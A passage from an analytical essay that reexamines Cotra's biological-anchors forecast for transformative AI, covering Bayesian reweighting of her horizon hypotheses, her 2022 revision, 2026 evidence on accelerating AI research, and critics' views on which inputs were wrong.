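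Data from ordinary work point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-based projections with records of internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the projections imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the forecasts he examined. A supporter of the long horizon would expect this if models are weakest where feedback is slow or ambiguous, although messy records and missing context could produce the same result.

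The ability to learn something new is a more direct test, because Cotra's default rested on the belief that TAI must learn unfamiliar skills efficiently. In January 2026 she listed in Planned Obsolescence some things AI probably still wouldn't do by the end of the year. One was matching a top player at a complicated new video game, with no guides to it in the training data and only as much time to learn as a person would have. Success would be much better evidence against the long horizon than a higher score on METR's software tasks.

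How much these abilities should change the weights is a matter of judgement. If they are twice as likely under the short or medium horizon as under any other hypothesis, Bayes' rule changes the truncated weights at three times a year from 14.5% to about 20% for the short horizon, from 32% to about 43% for the medium horizon, and from 18% to 12% for the long horizon. The two kinds of evidence then cancel out for the short horizon, which returns to Cotra's original weight. The factor of two is invented, and anyone who finds Naam's data persuasive would choose a smaller one.

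### Cotra's revision of 2022

In August 2022, before most of this evidence existed, Cotra moved her median forecast for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. By her account, the chance of TAI by 2036 rose from about 15% to about 35%, and by 2050 from about 50% to about 60%. Only some of her reasons concerned the weights.

| Reason | Effect on the date | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research may be enough to transform the world | Earlier | The curves and the weights |
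| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | The weights |
| A scaled-up language model deserves its own hypothesis | Earlier | The list of hypotheses and the weights |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | Slightly earlier | The weights on the most demanding cases |
| A dollar bought almost ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Earlier | The trends |
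| Success in AI attracts more investment and speeds up research | Earlier | The trends |
| Training data should grow in direct proportion to parameters | Later | The curves |

The first reason in her list was the most important. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most machine learning work might be enough, since the resulting systems could speed up the development of better ones, which could then automate the rest of science. A model for one field can be smaller than a model for all of them. Code also suits training with quick feedback, so she also moved towards the short horizon.

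One reader of Cotra's post objected that labour isn't the main bottleneck in AI research. The reader argued that recent records on two benchmarks had come from fairly unoriginal techniques and a great deal of computation, so automating the researchers might not speed up progress many times over. This matters for the weights because the short horizon hypothesis gets most of its extra support from the lower bar for transformative AI.

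Cotra decided that the first transformative models might not need to learn long, unfamiliar skills. This weakened the assumption that had made the long horizon her default in 2020. It didn't show that meta-learning was easier than she had thought, and she hadn't found much evidence that models could learn such skills with little training compute.

Cotra wrote that she now gave significant weight to the new hypothesis that TAI would take about as much computation as scaling a language model to roughly the size of a brain. The original short horizon averaged about 32 subjective seconds on a logarithmic scale, while a language model gets feedback after about one second. The new hypothesis is therefore about one and a half orders of magnitude below the middle of the short horizon.

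The correction to the price of computation may explain half of Cotra's ten-year revision. In the illustration, ten times as much computation per dollar moves the median from 2050 to 2045 with the weights unchanged. A forecaster who changed only the weights to get from 2045 to 2040 would have to move about 19 percentage points from the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses to the short-horizon hypothesis, almost doubling its weight. Cotra probably shifted less weight than that, since she also expected faster growth in investment and research.

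### Her statements in 2026

Cotra's recent forecasts are mostly about the automation of AI research and do not use biological anchors. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI would do nearly all AI research and development at the leading company by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would outperform the world's best human expert in any field. About a month later, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. She had expected the longest METR time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours, and now guessed it would be more than 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

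In November 2026 METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data the same month and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

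In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Cotra's comment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mother Jones also quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", but she was describing a simple extrapolation and has also called for far more concrete evidence. None of these statements includes a new median for TAI as she defined it in 2020.

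The lower bar of 2022 does affect the truncation, which assumes that a transformative model would by now have produced obvious economic growth. Under that bar, a system that doubles the pace of AI research is already part of the way to being transformative, and the largest training runs no longer count as clear failures. A forecaster who adopts it should therefore take less weight away from the lifetime and short horizon hypotheses than is taken away in the table.

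### Which part of the model was wrong?

By 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI much sooner than 2050, and several writers tried to explain why Cotra's date had been later. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander blamed the growth inputs. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and chip prices had been close, and most of the gap came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%.

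Cotra had started from the 16-month halving time for image classifiers and chosen slower rates. She reasoned that researchers can improve directly on a simple benchmark, but not on a transformative task that no model has yet performed. Alexander instead thought the benchmark misled her because classifying images was by then an easy task, with less room for improvement than the most advanced AI. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's figures.

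The illustration supports this diagnosis only if the diagnosis covers Cotra's limits on algorithmic savings as well as her rates. If algorithms triple the value of computation every year after 2025 but her limits stay in place, the median moves only from 2050 to about 2048, because the savings soon run out. Without the limits, it moves to 2036 or 2037. Her judgement that algorithms could save only two to five orders of magnitude of computation this century therefore affected the median more than her halving times did.

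Faster growth also makes the forecast date depend less on the weights. Growth of 10.7-fold a year covers the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution medians in less than 13 years, compared with more than 30 on Cotra's trends. The truncation above, which raised the median requirement by a factor of 25, delays the date by less than a year and a half. Starting from 3.6e29 FLOP in 2026, the updated illustration reaches 50% in about 2033.

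But that date holds only if growth continues at full speed for seven more years. If chip prices fall at Cotra's rate, the largest training run in 2033 would cost nearly $1 trillion, about three times her limit of 1% of American GDP. If spending slows before then, each order of magnitude will again take longer, and the medium and long horizons could still be many years apart. Alexander's claim that the weights hardly matter is right if the boom lasts long enough, but they matter more if it stops in the early 2030s.

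The LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, instead argues that the anchors are the wrong way to estimate the computation required, so changing the weights would only have combined six poor estimates differently. Some later forecasters have replaced the anchors. For example, the AI Futures Model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

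This criticism is hard to test with the dates forecasters now expect. Cotra's anchors and weights give a median in the early 2030s if growth is fast enough, so the arrival of transformative AI around then wouldn't show whether the anchors were right. Alexander couldn't tell whether averaging the anchors had worked as intended or by luck.

A wider argument about Open Philanthropy's past beliefs has focused more on the framework and its use than on individual inputs. Some participants thought producing such a model was a useful step even if it turned out wrong, but they distinguished this from relying on it to guide decisions. One defender thought that even a wild guess about the remaining distance, combined with an extrapolation of progress, had some connection to reality. Neither argument depends on how Cotra divided the 90%.

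A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten suggested another explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance. The reader thought that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the forecast date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little freedom because the study she used was the only suitable one at the time, and that her other inputs were roughly right. The reader answered that Cotra had found about five ways to shorten the forecast in her 2022 revision, and none was simply faster algorithmic progress.

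The reader's answer shows that Cotra had wide latitude in choosing the model's inputs, most of all the weights, because no data constrained them. It doesn't show that she chose them to reach a date she already had in mind. She had argued for the weights separately, and equal weights would have given nearly the same median.

### Why an arrival date would not settle the weights

Suppose TAI arrives in 2032, and the computation used for the largest run has grown 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4's level in 2026. To learn anything about the weights, a forecaster would have to estimate how much computation the successful run would have needed with 2020 algorithms. That depends on how much algorithms have improved since then, which nobody could measure directly for a transformative task.

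The next table shows how Cotra's original weights, without the catch-all, change under Bayes' rule for two different rates of algorithmic progress since 2020. The calculation assumes that the run used exactly the computation it needed.

| Hypothesis | Before | After, if algorithms improved 3× a year (requirement about 6e35) | After, if they improved 1.7× a year (requirement about 6e32) |
|---|---|---|---|
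| Lifetime | 6% | 1% | 4% |
| Short horizon | 22% | 15% | 28% |
| Genome | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Medium horizon | 33% | 44% | 42% |
| Long horizon | 17% | 20% | 10% |
| Evolution | 11% | 7% | 2% |

The same date lowers the weight on the short horizon at one rate and raises it at the other. The weight on the medium horizon rises at both rates but stays below 50%, because the curves overlap so much. The run might also have used far more computation than it needed, or a method that none of the six hypotheses describes.

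An arrival in 2032 would not refute the original forecast by itself either, since the forecast gave about a 10% chance of TAI by 2031. How the successful model learned would be more informative than when it arrived. If its developers published how much of the training computation went to tasks with feedback after seconds, hours or months, other researchers could estimate its effective horizon length directly.
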